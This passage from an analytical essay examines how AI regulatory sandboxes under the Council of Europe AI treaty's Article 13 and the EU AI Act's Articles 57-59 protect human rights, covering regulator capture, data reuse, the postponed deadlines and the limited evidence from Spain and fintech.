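Supporters see the same closeness as an advantage. CIPL (2025) describes sandboxes as "collaborative compliance", in which regulators and participants jointly design practical ways to meet legal requirements. The paper maintains that effective sandboxes still protect rights to a high standard. A regulator that knows the product in detail may well give better practical advice, but it is badly placed to judge a solution it helped to design.

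The treaty's requirement of independent oversight is only a partial safeguard. The drafters explain independence as sufficient distance from the executive and legislature. Stoyanova notes that they do not mention distance from private actors, which she considers a possible problem because companies may influence technical standards. Her criticism concerns oversight under the treaty generally, but it matters for sandboxes too. In the welfare example, the rule would help protect the overseer from pressure by public officials, but it may not protect the overseer from pressure by the company selling the software.

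A state could reduce the danger in two ways that Article 13 does not require. It could have one team advise participants and another investigate complaints. It could also give outside auditors access to the system, an option the drafters mention in their commentary on Article 16.

### A route to weaker rules

Sandboxes might weaken protection if an authority relaxes rules during a test or uses the results to argue for lighter rules afterwards. The drafters expect tests to help authorities interpret the legal framework or adjust it "where needed", but they do not indicate whether adjustments should make it stricter or lighter. Firms in a sandbox have good reason to point out burdensome rules, while the people those rules protect may not be present.

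Part of the reply is that Article 21 stops a state from relying on Article 13 to suspend existing rights. But it does not prevent a parliament from weakening its own law for other reasons, as long as the new law meets the state's human rights obligations.

Tests can also produce evidence for stricter rules. Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess whether a ban, moratorium or other measure is needed where it considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights. If the fraud model kept singling out one ethnic group despite repeated corrections, the sandbox results would give the state a reason to consider banning it.

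Hernández Ramos's argument about the treaty also counts against relaxing rules too readily. If regulation and innovation are compatible, a firm asking for a waiver should have to explain why advice on how to comply would not be enough.

### Whether "balancing" weakens rights

The drafters let Parties decide how to "balance the relevant competing interests" in each sphere while ensuring the protection of human rights. They also hope that sandboxes will help regulators balance innovation against the public interest. Critics could object that this makes rights one interest among several, which a promising enough product might outweigh.

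The words "while avoiding adverse impacts" in Article 13 seem to rule this out, but much depends on what counts as an adverse impact. Stoyanova, who cites Article 13 in a footnote on the phrase, finds the treaty's vocabulary of risk, impact and interference confusing. Article 9 also refers to "adverse impacts", and the drafters' commentary on it ties the term mainly to states' existing human rights obligations. Under those obligations, an interference with a right such as privacy may be lawful if it has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

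In Article 13, "adverse impact" more plausibly means an unjustified interference than any interference, because the broader reading would rule out many of the live tests the article is meant to enable. Deciding whether an interference is justified requires some balancing, within the limits of human rights law. A regulator could not simply weigh the city's expected savings against claimants' privacy. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing.

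The treaty does not spell out this test for AI. The zero draft did, requiring public bodies to have a legal basis and to consider necessity and proportionality before using an AI system. Stoyanova shows that the drafters weakened this provision in the next version and had removed it by July 2023. States bound by the European Convention on Human Rights must still apply the test to interferences with private life. The city would therefore have to show why it needed to send investigators to real households if it could have answered the same question while keeping the scores hidden from officials.

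## What sandboxes in operation have shown

The EU, which ratified the treaty in May 2026, already had its own rules on supervised testing when it became the first Party. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which argued for ratification, the European Commission wrote that the EU should implement the treaty only through the AI Act and, where applicable, other EU law. It listed "safe innovation and experimentation in controlled environments" among the subjects that the treaty and the AI Act both cover.

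Through its declaration on private actors, the EU also extends Article 13's invitation to companies that sell or use AI systems in the Union.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before the EU signed the treaty, so the Act's requirement to open sandboxes cannot be a result of ratification. The EU's experience with them is therefore evidence about supervised testing, but not about what Article 13 achieves.

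### From application to exit

Article 57 of the AI Act sets up the regulatory sandbox scheme. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, an unofficial consolidation, includes the EU's 2026 changes. The Commission added detail in an implementing regulation of 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose.

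Suppose an eight-person start-up is developing software that ranks job applicants. The Act classes such software as high-risk, so it must meet the strictest requirements short of a ban.

The start-up can apply to a national sandbox alone or with an employer that wants to use the tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 58* page, the authority must decide within three months, and small firms take part free of charge apart from exceptional costs. The November recitals give small firms priority if they meet the criteria. When choosing between applicants, the authority considers each project's legal difficulty, public benefit and novelty, and how much regulators could learn from it. A new safeguard for fundamental rights can count as novel, so the start-up might win a place with a better way of detecting discrimination. The start-up can appeal a rejection.

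The firm and the authority then agree a sandbox plan for a limited period. The plan covers the firm's objectives, the safeguards against risk and the support the authority will give. If the firm wants to rank real applicants, the plan must include that test, and the two sides must agree specific safeguards to protect the people involved.

During the test, the authority gives guidance on the Act and helps identify risks, particularly to fundamental rights, health and safety. If the tool processes personal data, as it almost certainly would, the data protection authority must take part and supervise the processing.

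The tool might mark down women who have taken parental leave. Article 57 requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to fundamental rights. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The authority also keeps its ordinary powers to correct infringements. But the same paragraph requires it to use its discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". An official deciding whether to stop a promising project therefore has a legal instruction to support innovation as well as a duty to protect people.

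When a firm leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also gives the firm written proof of the activities the firm completed successfully. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain products before sale, must take these documents "positively into account". According to the recitals, however, leaving a sandbox is not official approval and creates no presumption that the system complies with the Act. The firm still has to go through the normal conformity assessment.

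If a sandbox participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it is also protected from fines for infringing the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. This resembles a conditional no-action letter, except that the assurance comes from legislation.

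The firm remains liable for damage to third parties. An applicant who missed out on a job because of a faulty ranking could bring a claim, although success would depend on the applicable liability law. A company with eight employees and little money might not be able to pay much in damages, and Article 57 requires neither insurance nor a compensation fund.

### Reusing personal data

Article 59 of the EU AI Act lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The European Commission's *Article 59* page lists ten conditions, all of which a project must meet. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas, including health, transport safety and public administration. Developers must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be an effective substitute. They must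 keep the data in an isolated environment, restrict access, and delete it when participation ends or the retention period expires.

The condition with the greatest practical effect is that the processing must not lead to measures or decisions affecting the people whose data is used. In the earlier example, the city testing a welfare-fraud model could perhaps use Article 59 to score real claims while keeping the results from officials, but not to send investigators to the 100 households with the highest scores.

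That is a firmer limit than anything in Article 13, but it does not rule out the home visits altogether. Article 59 does not affect other legal bases for processing personal data, so the city could go ahead if national law provided one. The authority would still have to agree safeguards for the live test.

The authority must also publish a short summary of the project, its objectives and expected results. The summary would give claimants some chance of learning about the model. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data on law enforcement, border control, immigration or asylum, where the people affected may be least able to find out about a test in other ways.

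### Where the Act goes further than the treaty

| Matter | Article 13 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a scheme | Invitation to enable one, "as appropriate" | Duty to have at least one in operation at national level |
| Resources | No requirement | Member states must ensure sufficient resources |
| Entry | No rules | Published criteria, a decision within three months, free access for small firms |
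| Supervision | By competent authorities | Agreed plan, guidance, and a role for data protection authorities |
| Risk of harm | General aim of avoiding adverse impacts | Mitigation, a power to suspend, and continuing liability |
| Results | No requirement | Exit reports for participants and annual reports by authorities |

A member state can meet the duty by joining another country's sandbox if this gives it equivalent national coverage. Even so, the AI Act is much closer to the treaty's 2022 zero draft, which would have required states to ensure that a test environment was available, than to the adopted article.

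The Act's wording is narrower in one respect. Article 13 aims to avoid harm to democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, whereas Article 57 ties mitigation to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A tool that sends different political messages to different voters might damage an election without clearly violating any one person's rights. The European Commission treats democracy and the rule of law as part of the fundamental rights the Act protects, so a regulator could probably read Article 57 broadly enough to act against such a tool.

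The treaty would not hold the EU to this higher standard if the EU later repealed its duty to open sandboxes.

### One working sandbox, and a new deadline

The original deadline for national sandboxes was 2 August 2026. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin. Spain had the only working sandbox. Five member states were setting one up, four said they intended to, and sixteen had not communicated any plans. (These figures add up to 26, one short of the EU's membership.) According to The Regulatory Review, there was still only one working sandbox in May 2026, when the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline.

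A country without a sandbox may still have been preparing for one. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a pilot in which the German regulator simulated a sandbox. It also describes EUSAiR, a European project with pilots for up to 90 use cases between October 2025 and June 2026. Exercises like these can train staff and test procedures, but a simulation cannot show how a regulator behaves when a real firm wants to continue a risky test.

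The delay has several likely causes. Marcelin points out that member states had to design schemes and recruit staff before the Commission had adopted its detailed rules. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies a "triple challenge" of capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers. Participation is voluntary, so a state can open a sandbox on time and still attract few companies.

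The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* records that the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The regulation also allows the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level. It would mainly serve systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that developed the model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies would have priority. That priority may have little effect, because few small firms develop a general-purpose model and even fewer run a very large platform.

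Another change makes sandboxes less necessary for some developers. The Act already let companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The 2026 regulation extends this to high-risk AI in more regulated products, and lets member states create separate testing frameworks for AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. Developers using these frameworks must agree a testing plan with an authority, and the state must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Such a framework could arguably count as a "controlled environment" under Article 13 if the authority supervised the test, even if it was not called a sandbox.

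The Commission published a draft of its detailed rules on 2 December 2025, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on it in March. The final version came on 10 November 2026, a hundred days after the original deadline for the sandboxes. States now have common rules and nearly nine months to apply them.

The new timetable leaves little room for firms that hope to use a sandbox before the main duties begin. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. If a national sandbox opened on 2 August 2027 and the start-up applied that day, it might not get an answer until 2 November, which would leave one month to test its tool before the rules took effect. Developers of high-risk AI in regulated products have until August 2028.

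Late technical standards create a further problem. By October 2026, only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, was available. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, and a sandbox cannot give it that presumption. Once more standards are available, some firms may find that following them offers more certainty than months of supervised testing. Until then, a regulator's advice is probably more useful to firms, but the regulator also has less to base it on.

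### Design choices that affect protection

Claudio Novelli and co-authors, whose work Marcelin summarises, divide a sandbox into three phases. Before testing, the authority decides who may enter. During testing, it decides how realistic the conditions should be and how closely to reproduce normal oversight. Afterwards, it decides how participants leave and whether their results should simplify the conformity assessment. Novelli and co-authors argue that these choices need to attract innovators while still ensuring compliance. They also recommend separate tracks for early and late projects, since a team with a rough prototype needs different help from one preparing to sell a finished product.

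A regulator will learn more from a test on real job applicants than from one on invented CVs, but testing on real applicants also puts people at risk. Offering an easier assessment after the sandbox will attract firms, but it makes mistakes during the test more serious, because later assessors may rely on the results. An authority that offers both therefore needs the strongest supervision during the test, and enough staff to provide it.

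Marcelin warns that national authorities may have unequal resources, and that developers might choose the least strict sandbox. The Act's rule on recognition could make this more tempting, because participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU and a firm that finds a lenient authority can use its exit report everywhere. The November regulation sets common selection criteria and templates to reduce this risk. These should make procedures more alike, but they cannot ensure that an overstretched authority examines a system as carefully as a well-staffed one.

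On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU announced a recommendation on sandboxes in all sectors. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), it calls for procedures to stop harmful or failed experiments and for guidance on evaluating results. It also accepts that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, which goes further than the AI Act's protection from fines. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes the Commission's proposal for this recommendation as a quiet attempt at "bottom-up regulatory simplification". On that reading, tests would help governments decide which rules to simplify. This could remove pointless paperwork, but critics fear that sandboxes will weaken protection in this way.

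### Spain, Norway and the United Kingdom

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with twelve high-risk AI systems, according to Marcelin. In December 2025, the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the AI Act that drew on this experience.

Because the pilot covered high-risk systems, it is more relevant to Article 13 than a trial of low-risk software would have been. The agency's guidelines also make some of what it learned available to companies that did not take part. But twelve systems are very few, and firms that volunteer for supervision may be more careful than average. The number of participants and the publication of guidelines do not show whether the pilot protected anyone. To judge that, one would need to know what faults the agency found, what the developers changed and whether they would have found the same faults alone.

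Norway and the United Kingdom have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Marcelin, citing a 2022 European Parliament paper, notes that both had sandboxes for AI products before the AI Act. The UK has used sandboxes the longest, as they began there with financial technology in 2016.

If either country ratifies, it could probably point to its existing schemes as a response to Article 13. Both examples show that regulators can run AI sandboxes without the AI Act or a treaty requiring it. They don't show whether the systems in those sandboxes became safer.

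### What studies of financial technology can show

Much of the research on sandboxes concerns financial technology. Marcelin reports that studies suggest sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment in that sector, but does not say by how much.

If sandbox participants raise more money than other start-ups, the sandbox may have helped them, or they may have been likely to attract investors anyway, since regulators tend to admit promising firms. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing firms from an early intake with similar firms that entered later, before the later group has benefited. They can also compare applicants who narrowly gained a place with those who narrowly missed one.

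Even a well-designed study of this kind would not measure effects on rights. Investors care about whether a firm will make money, and may welcome a sandbox place because it lowers the risk of trouble with the regulator. Venture capital data does not cover the job applicants ranked by our start-up's tool, and investment could rise even if the tool became more accurate overall but worse for disabled applicants.

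Fintech is also an imperfect comparison. A customer who loses money on a faulty payment app usually chose to use it, can see the loss and may be able to get the money back. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked them, let alone that it did so unfairly. Regulators therefore cannot rely on complaints to reveal harm in an AI test as much as they can in a fintech test.

To study rights directly, researchers would need different measures, such as error rates for different groups, the number of wrong decisions that affected people, and how many of those people got a remedy. They would also need comparable systems that developers tested without a sandbox. Counting faults alone could mislead, because a good supervisor may find more of them than a poor one.

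### The claimed benefits against the evidence

The treaty's drafters listed six benefits of controlled environments, and the evidence for them is uneven. Regulatory learning has the clearest support from an AI sandbox, because the Spanish agency used its experience to write guidelines. This evidence is limited to one authority's guidelines, which explain existing rules but don't show that testing led to better ones. According to Marcelin, the World Bank also found that sandboxes can help regulators develop policy, but its evidence came from fintech.

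The fintech studies give some support to the claim that sandboxes improve legal certainty. Participants' accounts are useful evidence on this point, since a firm knows best whether it still feels unsure about the law, but they are much weaker evidence that a product is safe. CIPL, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, has compared existing schemes to identify what makes them succeed. It has advocated data protection sandboxes since 2019, so its conclusions are more useful as practical advice than as an independent test of whether sandboxes work.

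The case that sandboxes help small firms rests mostly on the rules. Free entry and priority access remove two obstacles, but the World Bank warned that extra administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of a sandbox. A fair test would compare the time small firms spend in a sandbox with the time they save on compliance afterwards.

Early detection of risk matters most for rights. The Act creates good conditions for it by requiring authorities to look for risks and developers to deal with them, but the Spanish figures do not show whether anyone detected risks early.

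The drafters also hoped that regulators would try different approaches and compare them. The EU's new templates may make this harder because they reduce the differences between sandboxes, though uniform procedures are fairer to applicants and discourage firms from shopping for a lenient authority. Authorities could still compare approaches if they deliberately varied one feature, such as how often they inspected a live test.

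People outside a sandbox may have little information on which to base their confidence. An authority can publish an exit report only if the developer also agrees, and a company whose product performed badly has a strong reason to refuse. Even the Commission needs the developer's agreement to see the report. Published reports may therefore make sandboxes look more successful than they are.

Annual reports should provide more information. National authorities must submit one to the AI Office and the European AI Board each year, starting a year after a sandbox opens, and must publish at least an abstract. The reports must cover incidents as well as good practice. The Europalov recitals also provide for the Board and the Commission to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly through an independent body. If a sandbox opens on the new deadline, its first annual report will be due from August 2028, when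 the last of the Act's high-risk rules take effect.
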